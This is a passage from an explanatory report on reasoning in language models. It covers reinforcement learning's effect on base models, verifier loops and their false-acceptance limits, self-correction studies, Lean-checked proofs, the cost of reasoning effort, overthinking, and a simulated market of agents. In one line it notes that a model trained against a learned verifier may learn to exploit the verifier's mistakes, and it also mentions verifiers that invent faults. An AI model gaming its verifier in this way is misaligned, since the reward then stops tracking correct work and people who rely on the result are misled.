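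But lucky guesses can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. They read the base model's traces for 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of them, at least one trace had sound reasoning. The base models also caught up in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a base model's most probable solutions more likely. If so, sampling from the base model in a way that favours those solutions should give the same gain without training. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the sampling method brought no consistent improvement.

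In a further experiment, the base model wrote the text, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. So most of the trained model's advantage comes from a small number of choices, but making them well takes more than inserting a few stock phrases. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, which suggests that some of the narrowing is avoidable.

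#### Longer runs and better signals

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, for the claim that prolonged training lets models solve some problems they could not solve before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more modest effect. Training first taught the model mostly to format its answers. After an apparent plateau, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy, measured without regard to format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a separate test of 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, the base model solved every one within 64 attempts.

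Developers can also change the training signal. *BroRL* (2025) recommends sampling many more traces per problem, because correct solutions that a small group misses can lose probability. In its simulations, large groups eliminated these losses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested partial credit on a small model that had to produce a particular movie quotation, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the exact quotation failed to teach it, but rewarding it for coming closer, letter by letter, raised its success rate to nearly 50%. This kind of partial credit requires a program that can measure how close an attempt is, and many decisions don't have one.

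#### Building new procedures from old steps

The clearest evidence for new ability comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who trained a small transformer from scratch and therefore knew all of its training data. It learned to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the step-by-step solution to harder problems.

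Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned only single steps and solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" directly instead of going through "bc". The problems in the hardest groups were longer than any used in the reinforcement learning, so the model must have learned these shortcuts on easier problems and applied them to the harder ones.

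Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then stalled, and it took many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful trace, while GRPO also makes whatever is common in failed attempts less likely. A similar test with Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits, gave the same overall result, so the effect isn't confined to a toy model.

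Researchers disagree about how much a model needs to know before it can combine skills in this way. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this worked only if the model had already seen examples of composition. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results on problems with three to five parts if its earlier training included two-part problems, but otherwise brought no gain, even though the model could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning brought strong gains on individual mathematical skills but little success at combining them, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

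*Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first. Compared with training on the original problems, this raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, training makes that solution more reliable. If it can do every step but never puts them together, training may be able to teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it first has to learn them another way, such as by imitating a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues found did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

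This fits most of the evidence. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested could already solve many of the problems occasionally, whereas Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems that their model could solve only by combining steps. But nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short training runs, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the leading models of late 2026.

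The dispute matters less for a buyer who asks once and acts on the answer. A model that finds the cheaper offer on 90% of attempts is better for that buyer than one that finds it on 5%, regardless of how training produced the difference. The base model's wider range is useful only to someone who can run it many times and has a verifier to identify the right answer at the time of the decision.

### Learned habits and fixed parameters

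R1-Zero's tendency to recheck its work came from 10,400 updates to its parameters. When someone gives a finished model the two offers, it normally receives no reward and its parameters don't change. The model may write 693, which leaves out the discount, and then correct the total to 628.20. It learned to make such corrections in training, but this one exists only in the context.

If the next buyer starts a new conversation with the same question, the model has the same parameters as before and is just as likely to leave out the discount. The developer could later train the model on both conversations, which would change the parameters for future buyers. Until then, the model can adapt to a buyer's situation only through the text in its context.

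## When does a verifier loop improve a decision?

A model that writes 693 and then corrects it to 628.20 has run a small verifier loop inside its own trace. Such loops can help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. How much they help depends mostly on how often wrong answers pass the check.

### Five ways to build the loop

| Loop | Procedure | Which answer comes out |
|---|---|---|
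| Self-check inside a trace | The model writes a step or an answer, writes a check of it, and continues from the result | The one it holds when it stops writing |
| Majority vote | Software samples N traces and compares their answers | The most common one |
| Best of N | Software samples N traces and a scoring model rates each | The one with the highest score |
| Step-by-step scoring | A scoring model rates every step, and software drops traces with weak steps | The one at the end of the best-rated trace |
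| Generate, verify and revise | A verifier accepts the answer or lists its faults, and the model tries again with the list in its context | The first one that the verifier accepts |

A simpler version of the last loop throws away the rejected answer and samples a new one from scratch.

A majority vote doesn't check whether answers are correct, so it can return a wrong answer if the model gives it often enough. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found problems that models solved in at most 1% of samples. A vote is almost useless on these problems, but a good verifier could still pick out the solution. The scoring models the paper tested often failed to do so, and taking more samples didn't always help.

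*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scoring models that judge the outcome from those that judge the steps of the reasoning. In the purchase example, an outcome scorer would assess only the letter B, while a step scorer could give a low score to the line that left out the discount. The survey cautions that even people find it hard to judge the quality of reasoning.

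Within a single trace, checking a recent step tends to help more than checking a finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of recent steps and 6.1 checks of finished answers per trace. The checks of recent steps often led to corrections, and these were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced. Most checks of a finished answer just restated it, whether or not it was right.

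### Exact, learned and self-administered checks

An exact verifier, such as a proof checker or code that recomputes an invoice, applies fixed rules. Software tests are exact only for the cases they run, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge answers. It can handle questions without fixed rules for checking answers, but it makes mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. A model can also judge its own work. This needs no second system, but it relies on the same parameters that produced the answer.

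Any of these verifiers can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. In a loop that retries until the verifier accepts an answer, a false rejection leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer.

### The ceiling on retrying

Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.3, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On any attempt:

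- the model gives a right answer and the verifier accepts it with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- the model gives a wrong answer and the verifier accepts it with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The verifier therefore accepts 41% of attempts, and the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts make the loop more likely to return an answer but don't make that answer more reliable. If the verifier accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the probability that the returned answer is correct is 0.27 / 0.284, or about 95%.

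| Maximum attempts | 20% false acceptance: right / wrong / no answer | 2% false acceptance: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% / 14% / 59% | 27% / 1% / 72% |
| 3 | 52% / 27% / 21% | 60% / 3% / 37% |
| 10 | 66% / 34% / 1% | 92% / 5% / 4% |
| Unlimited | 66% / 34% / 0% | 95% / 5% / 0% |

Making the verifier accept every right answer would help much less, raising the ceiling only from 66% to 68% if false acceptance stayed at 20%.

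The model's ability matters too. With the original verifier, if a model is right on 10% of attempts, only 0.09 / 0.27, or 33%, of its accepted answers are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise shows mathematically that when a verifier accepts all right answers, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises as the model gets weaker and doesn't depend on the number of samples.

#### Hard questions make it worse

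The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model is instead right 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half, its average is still 30%, and 66% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are still right. With unlimited retries, though, the loop eventually returns a right answer to 87% of the easy questions and a wrong answer to every hard one, so it is right only 44% of the time overall. The extra attempts go mostly to questions that the model can't answer, where any answer the verifier accepts is wrong.

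In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming problems. They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the accepted programs. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

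They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty of between 0 and 8 for accepting a wrong one, and a score of 0 if the loop returned no program. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties it was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. In the worked example, retrying loses on average if the penalty for a wrong decision is more than about 1.9 times the reward for a right one. A buyer who can decline to buy may therefore do better with a loop that sometimes returns nothing.

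### When the model checks its own work

Running the check twice could reduce false acceptance. If the second check were independent of the first, only 4% of wrong answers would pass both, compared with 81% of right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right would rise to 0.243 / 0.271, or 90%.

Now suppose that the wrong answers that pass all come from one misreading, such as overlooking the discount, and that the model repeats the misreading whenever it checks. Every wrong answer that passed the first check will also pass the second. The second check therefore removes some right answers and no wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right becomes 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.14), or 63%, slightly lower than with one check. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. The 20% figure is the same in both, so it isn't enough to determine where a particular model falls.

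Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how badly self-checking could go in the models of that time. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. These are the scores on the GSM8K word problems:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the correct answer deciding when to stop |
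|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column shows why earlier papers had reported success. Their loops stopped as soon as an answer matched the stored solution, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. This stopping rule requires already having the solution, which makes the loop unnecessary.

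Revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy p, spoils a share b of its right answers and repairs a share f of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, f has to be more than 21 times b for the model to improve, because a model that is already accurate has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose. The GPT-4 result comes from only 200 questions, so its fall of 6.5 points amounts to 13 answers, but Huang and colleagues found declines in every model they tested.

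With nine responses each, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% and a plain majority vote scored 88.2%, so sampling the copies separately helped more than having them criticise one another.

None of these models had the reasoning training described in the previous section, and more recent results are better. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers correctly 70 to 87% of the time, and revision fixed more answers than it broke. With each round, the models caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones still in the loop. This is partly a selection effect, because the model has already rejected any right answer still in the loop at least once.

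One way to make the check more independent is to give it different information. *SAFE* (2026) uses a separate verifier that compares each reasoning step with supplied evidence and returns feedback when a step fails. Another way is to train models directly to check solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to judge their own solutions became better at finding and correcting errors than models trained only to solve problems.

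### Training a verifier along with a prover

DeepSeek took this much further with proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. A proof has no final answer to compare, so rewarding correct final answers doesn't work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

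They built the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier, rewarding it for matching the mathematicians' scores. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed, so they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether those faults were real. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

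The prover's reward then covered both its proof and its own assessment of the proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

A model that submits a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and explains the faults correctly, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof that the model also rates as correct earns the full 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and repair faults before finishing.

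As the prover improved, the errors in its proofs became subtler, and the verifier needed new training data to keep up. Shao and colleagues generated this data by running many checks on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. In the last two rounds of training, this process entirely replaced human scoring.

For the hardest problems, the finished model generated, verified and revised proofs in a loop. It began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the faults it had found, and repeated the process until one proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. Mathematicians scored the results. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

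The verifier in the worked example accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. Under a rule that a proof must pass all 64 checks, a correct proof would survive with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Even at 99% per check, only 53% of correct proofs would survive. The rule works only with a verifier that very rarely rejects a correct proof. It also can't catch an error that all 64 checks miss for the same reason, so the mathematicians' scores are much stronger evidence than the unanimous passes.

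### Proofs that software can check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of this doubt. A model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. The AI system AxiomProver produces one file that states the problem and another that contains the proof, according to an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

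In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the work took months and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code, about 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. This is the best case for a verifier loop, since the proof was very hard to find but quick to check.

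*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, divides the check into four parts: the formal statement has to be the right one, the code has to compile, it has to prove that exact statement, and the proof has to be valid. The proof passed all four within about a day.

The formal statement needs care because Lean can't check whether it matches what the mathematician meant. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it, but a different mistake could produce a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended one. Buzzard also found that for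 about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the Lean proof may not correspond to the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Lean's check establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.

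Proof checkers can have bugs too. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Developers responded by writing more checkers, some of which come with proofs of correctness. Different people wrote these checkers in different languages, so they are unlikely to all share the same bug. A model that repeatedly checks its own work lacks this independence.

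### What could verify an economic decision?

Some parts of an economic decision are as easy to check as a proof. In the purchase, a few lines of code can immediately recompute both totals, compare them with the budget and block an order below the supplier's minimum quantity, all without error if the inputs are right. But the inputs can misstate the supplier's terms, just as a formal statement can misstate the theorem it is meant to express. If the supplier gives the discount only on orders of 150 units or more, the buyer's 120 units cost 693 from Offer A, but code that always subtracts 10% will approve a total of 628.20.

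A verifier can't check every part of a decision. Suppose a shop buys an item for 4 and sells 100 a week at a price of 6, for a weekly profit of 200. A model recommends a price of 7 and forecasts sales of 80, for a profit of 240. Code can confirm that 3 × 80 = 240, but not that the shop will sell 80. Past sales may support the forecast, but if a competitor responds by cutting its own price, the shop might sell only 60 and earn 180. In a laboratory game with stated payoffs, code can compute the best reply to any expected move, but it can't confirm that the rival will make that move.

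Checking the easy parts of a decision is still worthwhile, but errors in the other parts limit how much it can help. Suppose a good decision requires both correct arithmetic and a correct forecast, and the model gets the arithmetic right 80% of the time and the forecast right 60% of the time, independently. Without a check, 48% of its decisions are good. A perfect arithmetic checker raises that to 60%, and any further improvement has to come from better forecasts.

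#### Profit as a verifier

The shop could try the new price and see what happens. Suppose that the new price really would earn 40 more a week, and that weekly profit varies around its average with a standard deviation of 100. After one week at each price, the better price will show the higher profit only about 61% of the time. To make a difference of 40 twice as large as its standard error, the shop needs n weeks at each price, where

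40 = 2 × 100 × √(2/n)

so n is 50. That is almost two years of trading, during which costs, customers and competitors would all have to stay the same.

A one-week trial is therefore a poor verifier. Suppose that 30% of the model's proposed prices would earn 40 a week more than the current price, and the rest would earn 40 less. If the shop keeps every price that earns more in its trial week, it accepts 61% of the good prices and 39% of the bad ones, so only about 40% of the prices it keeps are improvements.

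A best-of-N loop that ranks plans by forecast profit tends to select overestimates, and the bias grows with N. For example, if a model proposes ten equally good plans, and its profit forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100, the highest forecast will be about 154 too high on average.

An economic verifier's accuracy is also hard to measure. Estimating its false-acceptance rate requires decisions already known to be right or wrong. Mathematicians can grade a proof, but a shop that raises its price never sees what it would have earned that week at the old price. A manager or a second model reviewing the shop's forecast may well catch an implausible one, but nobody can tell whether that reviewer accepts 2% of bad plans or 20%.

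A verifier loop doesn't check whether the goal is the right one. Every check on the cost of Offer A can pass even if the buyer would be better off paying more for faster delivery. A reviewer might ask about delivery, but only the buyer can decide how much a week's delay matters.

### How far models lag where checking is hard

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are weaker on tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, although most of it comes from AI research rather than business. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers for six days, with thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged that they made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the test did separate the part of the job that could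 be checked from the rest.

The evaluation group METR grades tasks by how long they take people. Its latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gains on some other tasks continued at an exponential pace.

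Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and expects the gap to close soon because verifiability is a matter of degree and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. However, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

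Todd's argument gives the shop reason to expect better forecasts of demand and competitors' behaviour. These would raise the share of good proposals, which improves the result of any loop. But the shop would still need many weeks of sales to confirm a small gain.

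## How much deliberation is worth paying for?

Reasoning costs money and takes time, so it is worth continuing as long as the expected gain in the value of the decision outweighs the price of the extra tokens and the delay. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 treated each computation as a decision with its own expected value.

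Suppose that 0.50 of extra computing raises the chance of the right choice from 80% to 85%. Let S be the stake, meaning the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one. The extra reasoning pays if

0.05 × S > 0.50

so the stake has to be more than 10. At a stake of 2, the reasoning is worth only 0.10 and loses 0.40. At a stake of 1,000 it is worth 50, a hundred times its cost. In the purchase of 120 parts, the stake is the 31.80 between the two offers, not the 628.20 on the invoice, so the same reasoning is worth 1.59.

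Delay can reverse the result. If the extra reasoning takes ten minutes and each minute costs the buyer 0.20, the total cost is 2.50, which is more than the extra reasoning is worth for the parts purchase.

The gain from more deliberation is hard to measure. A buyer would need to test about 460 decisions with known answers at each setting for a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy to be twice its standard error. Even then, some decisions could gain a lot and others nothing, and the average would not show it.

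### What more effort buys

Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that letting a model reason for longer could improve results more than adding parameters, according to Gema, Hägele and colleagues in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Researchers call this approach test-time scaling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions that the term also covers voting, checking and searching among unfinished traces, which have different costs and fail in different ways. If the budget goes to retries that a verifier checks, the verifier's mistakes limit how much results can improve.

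Most users now buy test-time compute through a reasoning effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a company that benchmarks models, gives results at five settings for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column here prices the output tokens at OpenAI's rate of $50 per million:

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens, whole test | Cost of those tokens |
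|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | $515 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | $910 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | $1,280 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | $1,615 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | $2,715 |

Moving from low to medium costs about $44 per point gained, and moving from high to max costs about $718. Extra high adds nothing over high, so a buyer who looked only one setting ahead would stop at high and miss the last two points. The buyer therefore has to compare each setting with all the higher ones. Index points can't be used directly in the rule because they combine many kinds of test and aren't probabilities of a right decision.

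In tasks with many steps, more reasoning can even reduce the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. When the model could carry only its own written notes from turn to turn, it scored 62.7% at max effort, and the run cost $26,098. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and the run cost $49,791, perhaps because a model that plans badly takes more turns. Scores didn't rise steadily with effort, since low effort scored only 17.5%. The surrounding software affected scores more than the effort setting did. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and high effort scored slightly higher than max.

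Claude Fable 5 ran a simulated vending-machine business best on high effort, not max, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Published scores can mislead buyers about which effort level to choose, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results at each model's highest available effort unless it notes otherwise.

How far the gains continue depends on the task. *WybeCoder* (2026), on writing formally verified programs, reports no sign of a plateau as computing increases by several orders of magnitude. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports little or no gain on 85 questions that require close inspection of an image. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to extra high multiplied the cost per question almost a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6% (two questions to nine). Spending 31 times more on Fable 5 brought no improvement.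 The models had failed to extract the relevant evidence from the image, and reasoning for longer didn't supply it.

### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which extra reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities or code, and has to answer how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning, but with long reasoning traces its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90% when the distraction was mathematical and about 80% when it was code. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the distractions but made mistakes when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. In one such question, the model reads that there is a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday among people "in a room" and has to answer how many rooms there are.

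Predicting students' grades from their habits is a task closer to business forecasting. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer about it, the model relied less on hours of study, which correlated with grades at 0.73, and more on sleep and stress, which were worse predictors. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this. A shop that wants a sales forecast may therefore gain more by supplying past sales than by paying for more reasoning.

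On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues' results depended on how they compared reasoning lengths. When they requested longer or shorter reasoning, the results were mixed. When they sampled five answers to each puzzle and ranked them by length, the longer ones were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. But reasoning may run long because the model is already having trouble, so length didn't necessarily cause the errors. The results from requested lengths are the better guide for a buyer choosing a setting. On standard arithmetic tests, the researchers found no such decline in accuracy with longer reasoning.

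There seems to be no published rerun of these tasks on the leading models of late 2026, but related experiments still find harm:

- *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking method. Without distracting material, longer traces went with lower accuracy on two benchmarks and higher accuracy on two others. With it, they went with lower accuracy on every benchmark and model tested.
- *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) included questions that had no determinate answer. Models recognised this in 77.1% of trials when they answered directly and in 62.1% when the prompt asked for the most reasoning. On questions that did have an answer, the length of the reasoning made almost no difference.
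- *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared low and high effort on 200 questions. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

Newer models still have this problem, though it varies by model and task. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes to earlier work, is that each added step is another chance to make an error. On this account, accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls, and the best length is shorter for more capable models.

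### How a model decides when to stop

A reasoning model ends its trace with a token that marks the switch to answering, and training shapes how likely the model is to produce that token at each point. If training rewards only correct answers, it does not penalize longer traces.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured overthinking in six open models of modest size. They cut each reasoning trace at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below the peak. The 9-point figure overstates the loss, because each peak was the highest of many noisy measurements and therefore partly luck. On a set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak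 but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so most of the extra reasoning there was wasted rather than harmful. The extra tokens may still have some use, because longer traces can be easier to monitor.

Guan and colleagues sort the remedies by when the system decides to stop reasoning. It can decide before it starts whether a question needs reasoning, set a cap on tokens in advance, or watch the trace and stop it partway. With perfect knowledge, the last method does at least as well as the other two, but the existing methods they tested fell short of what perfect knowledge would allow. *Settle* (2026) trains the model itself to produce the stopping token once its answer no longer changes. A stable answer can still be wrong, but more reasoning of the same kind is unlikely to change it.

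In commercial systems, the model decides when to stop reasoning, but the user's effort setting influences that decision. According to Hallie's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), effort in Anthropic's coding tool also affects how many files the model reads and how many steps it takes before reporting back. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles at medium effort and found that the more successful models used fewer reasoning tokens on average. They concentrated their reasoning on the hard puzzles, while weaker models used almost as many tokens on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

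The rule depends on the stake as well as the difficulty, but models seem to take little account of the stake. Fan and colleagues gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. A model following the rule would use more tokens on questions with many points per token of work, but these models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. In the 20-question exams, the number of tokens used on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. On average, five open models did substantial work on just 40% of those questions. When told to plan their budget, the models spread their tokens more evenly but didn't direct them to the valuable questions.

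These were open models with up to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the leading models may do better. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that three frontier models improved on four benchmarks when an agent explicitly chose which computation to do next. Until models reliably match their deliberation to the stakes, the buyer has to do so by choosing the effort setting.

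### A market that selects how much agents write

Competition can also determine how much agents deliberate, without anyone calculating the value of computation. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of twenty agents that answered questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its extended thinking turned off, so any working steps appeared in the ordinary reply. They differed only in their system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each question.

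Each agent started with a balance of 1,000 and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 per output token and nothing for mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. A third, neutral condition had no money, and two randomly chosen agents left in each round. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

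| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Output tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none could have worked out a strategy. The market removed some prompts and copied others. Prompts from late in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", and those from late in the second included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every final agent descended from a single founding prompt.

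Selection may not explain all of this change, because accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, though not by a statistically significant amount. That rise suggests that Claude's rewording may favour more careful prompts. Accuracy in the market with fines ended significantly above the neutral level, but token use did not. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token-charging market, where accuracy and token use both moved against the drift toward more careful prompts.

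Pilgrim and colleagues emphasise that accuracy collapsed even though agents were charged only for tokens. Agents that wrote more also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82, so selecting for lower token use also selected for lower accuracy. The value-of-computation rule gives the same result, because a wrong answer earned as much as a right one and any tokens spent on working were therefore a loss. An agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, and the average agent was still losing 60 a round at the end.

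No condition combined the fine for wrong answers with the charge for tokens, but the results allow a rough estimate of their joint effect. The accurate population used 283 more tokens per answer than the terse one and was right 84 percentage points more often. At 1 per token, the extra tokens are worth their cost if a right answer is worth at least 283 / 0.84, or about 337, more than a wrong one. The fine of 500 exceeds that, so a market with both the fine and the token charge should favour the accurate agents over the terse ones, although both would go bankrupt at a payment of 100 per answer.

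The experiment shows that selecting among prompts can change how much agents deliberate without changing the model's parameters. It can't show what would happen in a market with real customers, who might notice wrong answers and go elsewhere. The agents set no prices, couldn't communicate or trade, and faced only one type of problem, which a calculator can solve exactly. An instruction not to write out reasoning may also have less effect on models that always reason. Pilgrim and colleagues think that inaccurate agents are less likely to succeed where customers verify the work, but customers can't or don't check the quality of many services.

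### The falling price of a given score

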